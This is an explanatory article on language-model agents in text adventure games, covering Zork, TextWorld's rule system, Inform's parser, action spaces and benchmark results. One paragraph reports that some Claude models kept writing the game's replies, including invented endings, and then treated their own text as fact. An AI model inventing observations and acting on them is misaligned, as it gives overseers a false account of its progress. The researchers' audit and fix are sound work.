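# Language-model agents in text adventure games: commands, hints, puzzles and exploration

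## What a text adventure asks of a language-model agent

A text adventure, or work of interactive fiction, is a computer game that describes a world in writing and that the player controls by typing short commands such as "open mailbox" or "go north". Will Crowther wrote the first well-known example, Colossal Cave Adventure, in 1975 and 1976, basing it on his experience of caving, and Don Woods expanded it in 1977. Zork appeared the same year. Its developers later split it into three commercial games under the company name Infocom, and the first of these, Zork I, appears often in research on artificial players.

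In this research, an agent is a language model plus the program that reads each reply from the game and sends the next command. The agent starts with little more than an opening paragraph. It must learn by trial and error which places and objects exist, which commands work and, often, what its goal is.

### One run, command by command

The game in this table is invented for illustration. It has two rooms and four points: one for reaching the lamp room, one for opening the locker and two for lighting the lamp. The agent knows only what it reads in the game's replies.

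| Turn | Command | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Your task is to light the lighthouse lamp. **Boat Shed.** A steel locker stands against the wall. A doorway leads north. | 0 |
| 1 | open locker | The locker is locked. | 0 |
| 2 | north | **Lamp Room.** A great lamp stands here, unlit. There is a brass key on the sill. The shed lies south. Your score has gone up by one point. | 1 |
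| 3 | take key | Taken. | 1 |
| 4 | south | **Boat Shed.** A steel locker stands against the wall. A doorway leads north. | 1 |
| 5 | unlock locker with key | The locker swings open. Inside is a single match. Your score has gone up by one point. | 2 |
| 6 | take match | Taken. | 2 |
| 7 | strike match | The match flares, burns down and goes out. | 2 |
| 8 | inventory | You are carrying a brass key and a burnt match. | 2 |

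The Boat Shed and the Lamp Room are rooms, the genre's word for any distinct location, indoors or out. Rooms and the connections between them make up the map. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) note in *TextWorld* that going north and then south may not bring the player back to the starting point, and that a trapdoor in Zork locks behind anyone who goes through it. The inventory is whatever the player is carrying.

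A walkthrough is a complete list of commands that solves a game. For the lighthouse it has seven entries: north, take key, south, unlock locker with key, take match, north, light lamp with match. The agent in the table followed much the same route until turn 7, when it entered "strike match". The game accepted the command, but there was only one match, so no later command can light the lamp. This is a dead state, a position from which the player can't finish without restarting or restoring an earlier save. In a kitchen example from *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022), the recipe calls for a chopped carrot, and the player fails the task by slicing it.

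Games differ in how many points they offer, so researchers convert the result into a normalised score, the points as a percentage of the maximum. The lighthouse agent ends on 50. Its run would also have a step budget, the maximum number of commands it may issue. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a test suite whose current version dates from December 2026, allows 100 commands in its main experiments. The budget affects how a score should be interpreted. The walkthrough for Zork I collects only 29.1% of the points in its first 100 commands and needs between 300 and 400 commands to collect them all. Another route might collect points sooner, but a score of 20 on Zork I after 100 commands is better than it first appears.

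The program that connects the model to the game is the harness. In TextWorld, a few lines of Python reset the game, then repeatedly ask the agent for a command, pass it to the game and collect the new text and any reward until the game ends. *Playing With AI* (2026) uses the same arrangement for Zork I in a web browser. A script copies each of the game's replies to the model and types the model's answer back into the game, and the run stops when the model gives up, dies, wins or reaches the move limit. Cui and colleagues built a minimal harness, with a three-sentence prompt that sets the goal of finishing with the highest score, requests a single short phrase each turn and suggests the "help" command if the agent gets stuck.

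Several of Anthropic's Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to stop after one command. They went on to write the game's replies themselves, including invented endings, and then treated what they had written as fact. When Cui and colleagues audited runs by Claude Opus 4.8, 478 of 1,100 responses were continuations of this kind, and the average score on matched runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Their harness forwards whatever the model writes, so they gave the affected models a tool that submits exactly one command. The tool seems to fix this problem without otherwise helping much in the game, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.4 overall without it and 61.2 with it.

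### Why the state stays hidden

Researchers usually describe a text adventure as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a tuple of five parts, (S, T, A, O, R), each with a counterpart in the lighthouse.

S is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the world at one moment, for example that the player is in the shed, the key is on the sill, and the locker is locked with one unburnt match inside. A is the set of actions, here the commands an agent might type, most of which the game would reject. T, the transition function, gives the probability of each next state after a given command in a given state. In most text adventures one next state is almost certain, although Zork I has some chance events. O is the set of observations, the texts the player reads. R, the reward function,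 gives the points a command earns in a given state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the command. "Partially observable" means that the player receives an observation instead of the state itself. Côté and colleagues also specify a rule for which text appears, given the state and the last command, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of later rewards. An agent in training tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An experimenter who has a ready-made language model play the game doesn't need the discount and just reads off the score.

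The lighthouse example shows why an agent cannot rely on the latest reply alone. The description of the Boat Shed is identical at the start and at turn 4, but by turn 4 the player holds the key and can open the locker. The game replies "Taken." at both turn 3 and turn 6, for different objects. The commands "look" and "inventory" help a little but cover only the current room and the player's possessions. An agent therefore has to keep everything it has read and work out from it what is probably true now. Much of these games' difficulty and appeal comes from having to infer what is hidden, since a locked box with visible contents would make a poor puzzle.

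One state can also produce many texts, the reverse of the lighthouse, where one text fits several states. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) used a fantasy game that had up to 100 alternative descriptions for a single room and picked one at random on each visit.

Rewards are also sparse. Côté and colleagues estimate that most text adventures give a reward about once every 10 to 20 commands, even under perfect play. The lighthouse agent earned nothing for taking the key at turn 3, although the point at turn 5 depended on having it. An agent that learns only from points has to discover that connection.

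### Five frameworks

Current work mostly uses games from five frameworks, and Cui and colleagues draw 122 tasks from them. The table gives the properties of their selection.

| Framework | Content | Games | Average walkthrough (commands) | Reply to a failed command | Dead states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Generated cooking quests | 10 | 13.7 | Explains the failure | Yes |
| TextWorldExpress | Fast versions of small generated games | 16 | 33.1 | Explains the failure | Yes |
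| ALFWorld | Household chores | 12 | 5.8 | "Nothing happens" | No |
| ScienceWorld | Primary-school science tasks | 30 | 41.7 | Explains the failure | Yes |
| Jericho | Games written by people for people | 54 | 87.2 | Explains the failure | Yes |

Two of the averages are misleading. The TextWorldExpress average is high because nine of its sixteen games are versions of Simon Says, in which the agent repeats or recalls a list of 10, 50 or 100 commands. Those nine need about 480 commands in total, while the other seven need roughly seven each. The Jericho average of 87 is too low. Cui and colleagues list each walkthrough's score at different command budgets, and 33 of the 54 walkthroughs still gain points after their 100th command, five of them after their 500th. These scores alone put the true average above 160 commands. Counting at most 100 commands per game would give an average of about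 87.

TextWorld generates new games to order, and the ten cooking games here range from one room and one ingredient to twelve rooms and three ingredients. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs a text world with a matching simulated 3D house, so that an agent can learn a chore in words and then carry it out in the house. It has the shortest tasks but the least helpful replies. Every kind of failure gets the same two-word reply, and an agent that plays only the text half lacks the pictures that would have shown what went wrong. The agent also gets no points until the chore is complete.

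ScienceWorld simulates heat, electrical circuits, chemistry and living things in simplified form. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes ScienceWorld as having 30 task types on ten topics, and more than 200 kinds of object in linked places such as a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse. Many tasks have several solutions. For example, an agent can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace. Jericho is an interface to existing games. Its collection includes Infocom classics and later amateur work, from an office worker's bad morning in 9:05 to the Lovecraftian horror of Anchorhead, and the games share no single style, vocabulary or type of goal.

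### How researchers came to these games

The most obvious attraction of text adventures is that everything happens in language. When an agent fails while writing code or filling in a function call, it can be hard to tell whether it planned badly or misread the interface. Cui and colleagues argue that short English phrases remove that doubt, but they remove only part of it, because a text adventure accepts a small subset of English. Côté and colleagues count working out which commands a game understands among the biggest challenges of the genre, though a player can learn them by reading the error messages.

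The games also require an agent to act over many steps, which exposes weaknesses that don't show up when a model only answers questions. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) found in *ScienceWorld* that models of the time could easily state the conductivity of a known material but struggled to determine an unknown material's conductivity by experiment. In their tests, an agent with 1.5 million parameters trained through 100,000 steps of interaction beat a model with 11 billion parameters trained on a fixed set of expert demonstrations.

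Text adventures are also practical to run and score. The game's own program awards the points, so nobody has to judge the results, and the game needs no graphics card or web browser. Speed varies widely, though. Jansen and Côté measured one step per second for Jericho, 300 for TextWorld, and 32,000 for their own simulator when driven from Python. Jericho was slow largely because it had to find every command that would have an effect. These differences rarely matter when a language model is playing, because the model takes longer to choose a move than the game takes to respond.

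The first modern agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided only by rewards. In 2015, Narasimhan and colleagues built an agent that turned each description into a list of numbers and then estimated the long-term value of every command made of one verb and one object. On the fantasy game it completed 96% of quests, against 82% for a version that ignored word order and 5% for random play. TextWorld, released in 2018, could generate any number of practice games of adjustable difficulty. In 2019, Hausknecht and colleagues used Jericho to test agents on 32 games written by people. The best agent, which trained on each game separately and chose from a ready-made list of valid commands, averaged only 10.7% of the maximum score, against 1.8% for random play.

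General language models start with a great deal of knowledge about keys, chests and Zork itself, but at first this helped less than one might expect. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), Tsai, Zhou and colleagues had a person relay messages between ChatGPT and Zork I, with the valid commands listed at every step. ChatGPT scored 10 of a possible 350 points, or 15 when the person reminded it of its previous actions. Agents trained on thousands of plays of the game scored between 32.6 and 38.8. ChatGPT reached 40 when the person gave it stronger hints whenever it refused to choose, which suggests that some of its early weakness was difficulty staying in the role of a player. It was also poor at working out the map and at naming a sensible next goal. These results are from the chatbots of early 2023. In the December 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues report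 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 66.9% of the available points across Jericho in 500 commands, without a list of valid commands.

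## How TextWorld generates and runs games

TextWorld is a Python library from Microsoft Research that builds and runs text adventures from a short specification, such as the number of rooms and the length of the quest. It represents each generated game as a list of facts and a set of rules that change them. The library therefore always tracks the game's exact state, which an agent has to infer from text descriptions.

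### Facts and rules

A fact is a relation and the things it connects, such as in(apple, fridge). Consider a one-room cooking game, made up for illustration, whose cookbook tells the player to dice a potato, roast it and prepare the meal. With P for the player and I for the inventory, it starts from ten facts:

```
at(P, kitchen)      at(fridge, kitchen)   at(counter, kitchen)
at(stove, kitchen)  at(oven, kitchen)
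open(fridge)        in(potato, fridge)    on(knife, counter)
raw(potato)         uncut(potato)
```

The recipe also consists of facts. TextWorld's source code for cooking games creates an ingredient object, links it to the potato, marks it as diced and roasted, and keeps it off the map, where the player can't find it.

Côté and colleagues write TextWorld's actions as rules in linear logic. Unlike ordinary logic, linear logic lets a step use up a fact, so the fact stops being true. The first rule below comes from their paper. The other three are simplified rules for cutting and cooking in the same notation.

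```
take(F, C) :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ $open(C) ⊗ in(F, C)  ⊸  in(F, I)
dice(F)    :: $in(knife, I) ⊗ $in(F, I) ⊗ uncut(F)  ⊸  diced(F)
roast(F)   :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(oven, R) ⊗ $in(F, I) ⊗ raw(F)  ⊸  roasted(F)
fry(F)     :: $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(stove, R) ⊗ $in(F, I) ⊗ raw(F)  ⊸  fried(F)
```

F, C and R stand for a food, a container and a room, and ⊗ means "and". A rule removes the facts to the left of the arrow ⊸ and adds those to its right, except that it requires but keeps any fact marked with a dollar sign. The first rule applies when the player is in the same room as an open container with food in it. For a potato in a fridge, it replaces in(potato, fridge) with in(potato, I), so the potato is never in two places.

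The engine finds the actions available to a player by filling the blanks of every rule in every way the current facts allow. At the start of the potato game, the player can take the potato, take the knife or close the fridge. The player can't open the fridge, because that rule requires closed(fridge). The engine can map the whole game by repeating this from each new state until it finds no unseen states. This only works for small games, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects.

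A winning run takes six commands:

| Command | Facts used up | Facts created | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| take potato from fridge | in(potato, fridge) | in(potato, I) | 1 |
| take knife from counter | on(knife, counter) | in(knife, I) | 1 |
| dice potato with knife | uncut(potato) | diced(potato) | 2 |
| cook potato with oven | raw(potato) | roasted(potato) | 3 |
| prepare meal | in(potato, I) | in(meal, I) | 4 |
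| eat meal | in(meal, I) | consumed(meal) | 5 |

The player gets one point each for picking up the ingredient, making each correct cut, using heat correctly each time, holding the finished meal and eating it. Dicing and roasting can come in either order. The cookbook lists cutting first, but cooking comes first in the generator's walkthrough.

If the fourth command is instead "cook potato with stove", the game replaces raw(potato) with fried(potato), because a stove fries, an oven roasts and a barbecue grills. Roasting requires raw(potato), no rule restores it, and the kitchen has only one potato, so the player can no longer complete the recipe.

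To catch such mistakes, the generator records a set of losing facts for each ingredient, which cover the wrong cooking methods, the wrong cuts, burning the food and eating it too early. When one becomes true, TextWorld's environment code ends the game as a loss. The lighthouse player in the previous section was not notified after wasting the match.

### From a specification to a playable file

TextWorld first generates a map by laying out rooms with a random walk on a grid. The experimenter sets the number of rooms, the size of the grid and whether doors separate the rooms. A small grid packs the rooms together and tends to produce loops. TextWorld then spreads objects evenly across the rooms. Portable objects can lie on the floor, sit on or inside other objects, or start in the player's inventory. Cooking games use a more realistic layout, in which the kitchen may adjoin a pantry or a backyard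 but never a supermarket.

The generator then builds a quest, a sequence of actions that wins the game. It applies a rule to the starting facts, applies another to the result, and continues to the requested length. Most chains built this way would be pointless, such as opening and closing a fridge repeatedly. Each action after the first must therefore require a fact that the previous action created, and the generator discards any chain that returns to an earlier state. "Open fridge, take apple, eat apple" is valid because opening the fridge creates open(fridge), which taking the apple requires, and taking it creates in(apple, I), which eating requires. The facts created by the last action become the winning condition, which the player may meet by any route.

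Searching forwards for a quest with a particular ending becomes impractical as games grow, so the generator can also run the rules in reverse. For the apple quest, it starts from the final action, eating the apple, and puts the player in the kitchen with an apple in the inventory. To undo "take apple", it has to put the apple somewhere, so it creates a fridge and places the apple inside. To undo "open fridge", it closes the door. This gives the starting state, and the game must have a solution because the player can open the fridge, take the apple and eat it.

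The cooking games don't use this chaining. Their code sets the goals directly from the recipe, so a game can have several ingredients that the player may prepare in any order.

TextWorld generates its text from a context-free grammar, here a set of sentence templates with slots that the program fills with names and adjectives. For a red box, a template might produce "There is a box here. It is red." Some adjectives are clues, since a red key always opens the red chest. TextWorld can render the same game in two themes. A tiny grape and a dusty bench in the house theme become "adj9 snack3" and "adj44 stand0" in the basic theme. The opening instructions can spell out every action, name only the last one or leave the player to work out the goal.

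Finally, TextWorld translates the game into Inform 7, a programming language for writing interactive fiction, and compiles it into a story file. By default, the command-line tool *tw make* produces a z8 file, which runs on the Z-machine, the virtual computer that also runs Infocom's games. During play, the story file interprets commands and prints replies, while the Python library tracks the facts.

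### Coins, treasure and cooking

TextWorld comes with several ready-made families of games, three of which recur in the research. The simplest is *Coin Collector*, which TextWorld's documentation describes as a chain of rooms with the player at one end and a coin at the other. The coin is the only object the player can pick up, so the game only requires navigation. Experimenters can make this harder by adding dead-end side rooms.

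*Treasure Hunter* puts the player and two objects in a random maze. The opening message names one of the objects. Picking it up scores +1 and picking up the other scores −1, and either one ends the game. There are thirty levels of difficulty:

| Levels | Rooms | Quest length (commands) | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1 to 5 | None |
| 11–20 | 10 | 2 to 10 | Closed doors and containers |
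| 21–30 | 20 | 3 to 20 | Locked doors and containers |

Côté and colleagues tested two agents on this family of games. Other researchers had built both agents for hand-written adventures. Each agent played 100 new games at each of nine levels, with up to 1,000 commands per game. At level 1 they scored an average of 0.75 and 0.78. At level 5 both fell to about −0.35, probably because the right object is then at the far end of a five-room map and the wrong one is usually nearer. At level 30 each averaged 0.04 and used more than 900 commands. A player that picked at random from the list of admissible commands averaged 0.26 at that level in about 108 commands, but the comparison is loose because the two agents had no such list.

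The cooking games come from a competition that Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems* (2018) announced, which ran from December 2018 to May 2019. TextWorld's *The Cooking Game*, a page of the library's documentation, sets out the options:

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| recipe | Number of ingredients, from one to five |
| take | How many of them the player has to find |
| go | Number of rooms: 1, 6, 9 or 12 |
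| open | Whether doors and containers start closed |
| cook, cut | Whether ingredients need heat or a knife |
| drop | Whether the player can carry only a few things |

With the drop setting, if a recipe has two or more ingredients, the player can carry exactly as many objects as there are ingredients. A player holding all three ingredients of a recipe must therefore put one down to pick up the knife, and then remember to pick the ingredient up again.

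The generator also adds distractors, foods the recipe doesn't need. For an ingredient with a two-word name, it looks for one food that shares the first word and one that shares the last, and puts them in the same place as the ingredient. A red potato might share its shelf with a red onion and a yellow potato. The generator then places a random number of other foods around the house. Picking up the wrong food does no harm in itself, but it wastes a command and, under the drop setting, an inventory slot.

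*TALES* uses ten of these cooking games, one for each level of difficulty. According to Microsoft's project page for the suite, level 1 takes seven commands and offers three points, which fits a game whose single ingredient needs only cutting, with one point each for cutting it, making the meal and eating the meal. Level 10 takes 44 commands and offers eleven points, which fits a game where the player earns nine points for finding, cutting and cooking three ingredients and two more for the meal. The ten walkthroughs average 13.7 commands, so the eight levels in between must average about eleven, and most of the games are short.

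*BALROG* (2024), which tests models on several kinds of game, instead uses all three families and varies the number of rooms, the obstacles and the distractor rooms.

### What the interface can expose

An agent playing through TextWorld normally receives only the text that a human player would see. The experimenter can ask for much more. TextWorld's documentation of its core module lists, among other items:

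- all the facts that are currently true;
- the score, the maximum score and whether the player has won or lost;
- the admissible commands in the current state;
- the command templates, such as "take" followed by a blank for an object;
- the facts that would win or lose each quest;
- a sequence of commands that leads to victory from the current position.

The library can work out a winning sequence of commands from the current state because it tracks the game after every command. If a command follows that sequence, the sequence gets shorter. If the player strays in a way that can be undone, the library adds the commands needed to reverse the change. The sequence may not be the shortest one.

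TextWorld also uses this sequence to compute a finer reward than the game's own points. A command earns +1 if it shortens the winning sequence, −1 if it lengthens it and 0 if it doesn't change its length. In the potato game, taking the knife earns no points from the recipe but earns +1 here, because it cuts the number of remaining commands from six to five. Closing the fridge before taking the potato earns −1, because the player will have to open it again. An agent in training therefore gets feedback on nearly every command, which greatly reduces the problem of sparse rewards.

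These features allow experiments that would be difficult with hand-written games, from which the library can extract much less, such as changing one element of a game while keeping the rest fixed. The cooking generator draws its map, objects, quest and wording from separate streams of random numbers, and another seed controls the recipe. An experimenter can therefore change only the recipe and keep the same house, with the same foods in the same places. If an agent succeeds with one recipe and regularly fails with another, the layout cannot be the reason.

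Experimenters can also control what an agent has seen before testing. The cooking generator divides its foods into separate sets for training, validation and testing, and divides the ways of preparing the training foods as well. A test game can then include a vegetable the agent has never seen and a familiar one it must cut or cook in a new way. This lets experimenters distinguish an agent that has learned how recipes work from one that has memorised particular recipes.

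Researchers can also remove a difficulty to see how much it mattered. Giving an agent the full list of facts turns the partially observable game into a fully observable one. If the score barely changes, the agent's trouble was not in working out the hidden state. The facts also help diagnose finished runs. Cui and colleagues replayed their agents' commands against the true state to find attempts to use objects that were not there.

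Showing an agent the admissible commands usually raises its score, so two results on the same game are comparable only if both papers report what the agent could see. The information TextWorld exposes can also be wrong. Its changelog lists a bug, fixed in May 2021, that had made cooking games with more than one ingredient impossible to solve using only the admissible commands. An agent restricted to that list would have failed those games regardless of its ability. TextWorld also cannot supply a winning sequence for cooking games with the drop setting.

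### TextWorldExpress

TextWorld is slow for agents that learn from hundreds of millions of attempts, so Jansen and Côté wrote a faster simulator, TextWorldExpress. They programmed each game directly in Scala instead of using TextWorld's general system of logic rules, Inform 7 and the Z-machine. The simulator also works out the valid commands as it runs the game. They estimate that a billion steps takes about 38 days with TextWorld and roughly an hour with TextWorldExpress.

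In an even faster mode, the simulator computes every possible path through a game in advance and then looks up each reply. This mode reaches four million steps per second on one processor thread. But the number of paths grows so quickly that a one-gigabyte file covers only the first 8 to 12 commands of a single game.

The gain in speed came with two main drawbacks. Adding a new game to TextWorldExpress takes about a day of programming, whereas TextWorld users can describe one in a language made for the purpose. The parser is also much stricter, accepting a command only exactly as it appears on the list of valid commands. This does not affect agents that pick from the list, as many did in 2022, but a language model that writes its own commands may have the right idea and still get an error for using a synonym, a different phrasing or a misspelling. The "help" command is less useful too because,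 as Cui and colleagues note, it only repeats the goal.

Language models are slower than either simulator, so the extra speed of TextWorldExpress doesn't seem worth its stricter parser. Microsoft's project page for *TALES* acknowledges this, but *TALES* still uses the fast version where one exists. As a result, a model's score on the TextWorldExpress games partly measures how well it handles a strict parser.

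Jansen and Côté use one map generator for all their reimplemented games, with up to eleven rooms in an ordinary home. Their *Coin Collector* therefore takes place in a house, and the player can no longer be sure of finding the coin by always moving on to a new room. Results on one version are a poor guide to results on the other. They also included *TextWorld Commonsense*, in which the player has to put household objects where they belong, such as a dirty dish in the dishwasher. The game gives no hint of where things go, and the test games use different objects from the training games, so an agent must already know where objects belong.

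### Limits of generated games

The control that makes these games useful also limits their variety. Their text comes from a few templates and soon becomes predictable. Côté and colleagues acknowledge that a grammar of this kind makes it hard to connect one sentence to the next. The games also have few verbs, with at most fifteen types of action in each of the three TextWorldExpress benchmark games. A player of a hand-written adventure may need to dig, swim or bribe someone, and has to discover that the game accepts those verbs.

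Quests from TextWorld's automatic generator are simple chains in which each action depends only on the one before. Côté and colleagues contrast these with the quests in ordinary text adventures, which often have several branches. In the framework they describe, nothing happens unless the player acts, so a door can't lock by itself after ten turns. The generator doesn't create other characters to talk to. Outcomes are deterministic, which makes experiments easy to repeat but means that an agent never has to recover from bad luck.

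Strong models now have little trouble with this kind of game. On the ten cooking games in *TALES*, eight of the ten best models with complete results score 100%, and the other two score at least 98.7%. Smaller models still fail many of these games, so they remain useful for testing those models. Harder games are easy to make, since the generator allows five ingredients and level 10 uses three. But a longer recipe mostly adds more fetching and chopping, and an agent that can follow a three-ingredient recipe through twelve rooms has already shown most of the skills these games can test.

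## How a game interprets typed commands

A text adventure's parser turns a typed line into an action or an error message. It accepts only a small part of English, and an agent has to learn which part mostly from error messages. One of the best documented parsers belongs to Inform, whose current version, Inform 7, is used by TextWorld to write its games. According to the published source code, Inform 7's *Parser*, this parser is almost unchanged from an older version of Inform.

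### A command that works

Suppose the lighthouse game from the first section is written in Inform. The player has just unlocked the locker, can see the match inside and types "take the match from the locker".

The parser splits the line into six numbered words and looks each one up in the game's dictionary. Inform builds this dictionary when it compiles the game, from the names of objects, the verbs and prepositions in the grammar, and certain other words in the source code. A word that isn't in the dictionary gets the value 0. Only the first nine letters of a word count, so the game treats "lighthouse" and "lighthousekeeper" as the same word.

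Next, the parser works out who should act. In "saint peter, take the keys from paul", an example from Inform's *How verbs are parsed*, the words before the comma name St Peter as the actor. The lighthouse command has no comma, so the player is the actor. The parser then reads the next word as the verb. A direction on its own, such as "north", counts as "go north".

Each verb has a list of patterns. This is a simplified list for "take", with brackets around the parts that stand for objects:

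```
take / get / carry / hold
   out                               -> Exit
   [objects]                         -> Take
   [objects inside] from [object]    -> Remove
   in [object]                       -> Enter
   [objects inside] off [object]     -> Remove
   off [object the player has]       -> Disrobe
   inventory                         -> Inventory
```

The parser tries the patterns from the top and accepts the first one that fits all the remaining words. The Take pattern fits "the match" but leaves "from the locker" unmatched, so the parser tries the next pattern, which fits everything. It has now parsed the sentence into four items: an actor (the player), an action (Remove), an object (the match) and a second object (the locker).

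A phrase can fill one of the brackets only if it names something in scope. Inform's *Scope and what you can see* defines scope roughly as the compass directions and whatever the player is carrying or can see. The match is in scope because the locker is open. Finally, the game runs its routine for Remove, which checks that nothing prevents the action, moves the match to the inventory and prints a reply.

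When a command could refer to several objects, Inform's parser scores each one and picks the highest. *Helping the parser out of trouble* gives the scoring rules. Suppose the player is carrying one coin, another lies on the floor, and the player types "take coin". Each coin gets 500 points for fitting the pattern, 100 for not being concealed, 10 for not being scenery and 5 for not being the player. The coin on the floor gets 60 more for its position and the carried coin gets 40, so the parser picks the one on the floor, by 675 points to 655.

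If the scores tie and the objects differ, the parser prints a question such as "Which do you mean, the bronze coin or a gold coin?" When the player answers "gold", the parser inserts the word into the original command and starts again with "get gold coin". An agent has to recognise that one word is the right reply here, and the exchange uses an extra command from its step budget.

A single command can also act on several objects, which saves steps. Inform's *Tokens of grammar* gives the example "put everything in the rucksack", where the parser leaves the rucksack itself out of "everything".

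### Three commands that fail

At the start of the lighthouse game, the key is in the Lamp Room and the locker in the Boat Shed is locked. These three commands fail at different stages:

| Place | Command | Reply | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp Room | grab key | That's not a verb I recognise. | The verb is wrong, but the key may be there to take. |
| Boat Shed | take key | You can't see any such thing. | The verb is fine, but nothing called a key is in scope. |
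| Boat Shed | open locker | The locker is locked. | The wording is fine, but something in the world has to change first. |

"Grab" fails because the game's author didn't add it as a synonym for "take". The remedy is to try another verb.

The reply to "take key" is harder to use because the player would get the same reply after misspelling the key's name or asking for something that exists nowhere in the game. Inform's designers did this deliberately so that players couldn't test which words were in the dictionary. Infocom's parser typically answers an unknown word with "I don't know the word 'tarantula'". An agent can therefore rule a word out for good in an Infocom game, but in an Inform game the object might still be in another room.

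Scope can also change in ways a player doesn't expect. In a dark room, a player can switch on a lamp they are carrying. If they put the lamp on the floor and switch it off, it goes out of scope and they can't switch it on again, unless the game's author has changed the rule. The parser replies that they can't see any such thing, even though they have good reason to think the lamp is there.

The parser can interpret "open locker", but the action itself fails. Replies to this kind of failure are often the most useful because they identify the obstacle. For example, Inform's manual describes a locked chest inside a sealed glass cabinet. The parser accepts "unlock chest with key" because the player can see the chest, but the game replies "The solid glass cabinet is in the way."

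An error message can also mislead. A failed command has failed against every pattern for its verb, often in different ways, but the parser prints only the message that comes first in a fixed ranking. "I didn't understand that sentence" ranks last. When a player types "take key" in the Boat Shed, the pattern that needs the word "out" fails with that message, while the Take pattern fails because no key is in scope. The parser prints the message for Take, which is helpful here. In other cases, the highest-ranked message may concern a pattern the player never had in mind.

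Authors can change the messages too. Inform 7's *Printing a parser error* lists more than twenty, including "You aren't holding that!" and "You seem to have said too little!", and shows how to replace them all with "That's a rum thing to say, and no mistake." An agent reading that line would learn only that something had gone wrong. Even an accepted command can be hard to judge. The manual's example of a new verb is the magic word "xyzzy", which prints "Nothing happens" unless the author has given it an effect in a particular place, so trying it in one room doesn't show that it is useless.

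### Forgiving parsers, strict parsers and "Nothing happens"

Cui and colleagues sort the five frameworks by whether the parser can take similar phrases to mean the same thing. The parsers in TextWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho can, but those in TextWorldExpress and ALFWorld can't.

In Inform games, this tolerance comes mainly from lists of synonyms that people wrote by hand. The standard library covers about 100 verbs, and one entry treats thirteen words, including "hit", "break", "torture" and "murder", as the same verb. This helps players who can't guess the exact word, but the game then treats breaking a thing and punching it as the same action unless the author separates the two. Beyond the standard verbs, tolerance depends on how many alternatives the author thought of.

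TextWorldExpress has no such lists. In its cooking game, every command must take one of fifteen forms, which Jansen and Côté set out in full:

- **General:** look around, inventory, examine _, move _, open _, close _, take _, put _ in _
- **Cooking only:** read _, cook _ in _, chop _, slice _, dice _, eat _, prepare meal

A player has to type "move south" because "go south" isn't on the list. An agent can also go wrong by reusing wording from a nearly identical game. TextWorld's cooking games accept "cook potato with oven", but the list for TextWorldExpress has "cook _ in _". The sample game in Jansen and Côté's paper includes "cook yellow bell pepper with the oven", so either the list is incomplete or even the people who built the simulator can easily get the wording wrong.

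ALFWorld gives agents the least help when a command fails. If an agent tries to pick up an apple and the game replies "Nothing happens", the agent may have phrased the command badly, the apple may be somewhere else, or the agent may already be holding something, since ALFWorld allows only one object at a time. The agent has to change one thing at a time and see what works. Strong models now cope with this. Eight of the ten best in *TALES* complete all twelve ALFWorld chores, which are short enough to leave plenty of steps for guessing.

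### How many commands are possible

A game's vocabulary gives a rough measure of the problem facing an agent that knows no English. Hausknecht and colleagues take a game with 700 words in its dictionary and an agent that writes four-word commands. If any word can go in any position, the number of possible commands is

700 × 700 × 700 × 700 = 700⁴ ≈ 240 billion.

Nearly all of these are nonsense, such as "key the north eat". The authors therefore have the agent choose an action template, a command pattern with blanks for objects, such as "put _ in _". Templates resemble the patterns in the Inform grammar above, and Jericho can extract them from each game along with the dictionary. A typical game has about 200 templates with at most two blanks each, and any of the 700 words can go in a blank:

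200 × 700² = 98 million.

Zork I has 237 command templates and a vocabulary of 697 words. If every template had two blanks, there would be 237 × 697² ≈ 115 million possible commands, about 1/2,000 of the roughly 236 billion possible four-word sequences. The true number is lower because some templates have fewer than two blanks. In the 2015 study by Narasimhan and colleagues, the largest set of commands had only 222 entries.

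Most commands that can be built from the templates are still nonsense, such as "put north in troll". Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that, of roughly 100 million parseable commands, perhaps 100 would change anything at a given moment. An agent choosing at random from the templates would find one about once in a million tries.

The number of possible commands is a poor guide to how hard a game is. Across the Jericho games it ranges from 7 million in 9:05 to about 2.3 billion in Trinity, but all the agents that Hausknecht and colleagues tested scored zero on 9:05 because the game gives a single reward at the very end. The counts also assume an agent that doesn't know which words belong together, and much of the progress since 2019 has come from agents that do.

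### From templates to free text

*Template-DQN*, a reinforcement-learning agent that Hausknecht and colleagues built to use templates, estimated the long-term value of every template at each turn and, separately, of every word for each blank. It then combined the highest-valued choices, which did not always fit together. For example, if "take _" was the best template and "north" the best word, the agent would produce the nonsensical command "take north".

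The agent's designers also trained it on which templates and words appeared in the list of currently valid commands, to steer it towards sensible choices. It still averaged 6.1% of the maximum score over 32 games, against 10.7% for the agent that picked from that list. The template agent did better than the list-based one on a few games, including Omniquest, where many of the valid commands come from the same template. It scored 16.8 of 50 points there, and the list-based agent scored 5.

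*NAIL*, an agent with hand-written rules for mapping a game and trying out objects, averaged 4.9%. It needed no list and played each game only once, without training, whereas the other two agents trained on each game for at least a million steps.

*Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) used a language model to propose commands. The researchers started with GPT-2, a general model with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 426 transcripts from ClubFloyd, a group that regularly plays text adventures together. The transcripts cover 590 games and supplied about 223,500 examples of a situation and the command a person typed next. The researchers deleted commands that the games had not recognised, so the remaining commands used only wording that some parser had accepted. They also excluded transcripts of the games they would use for testing.

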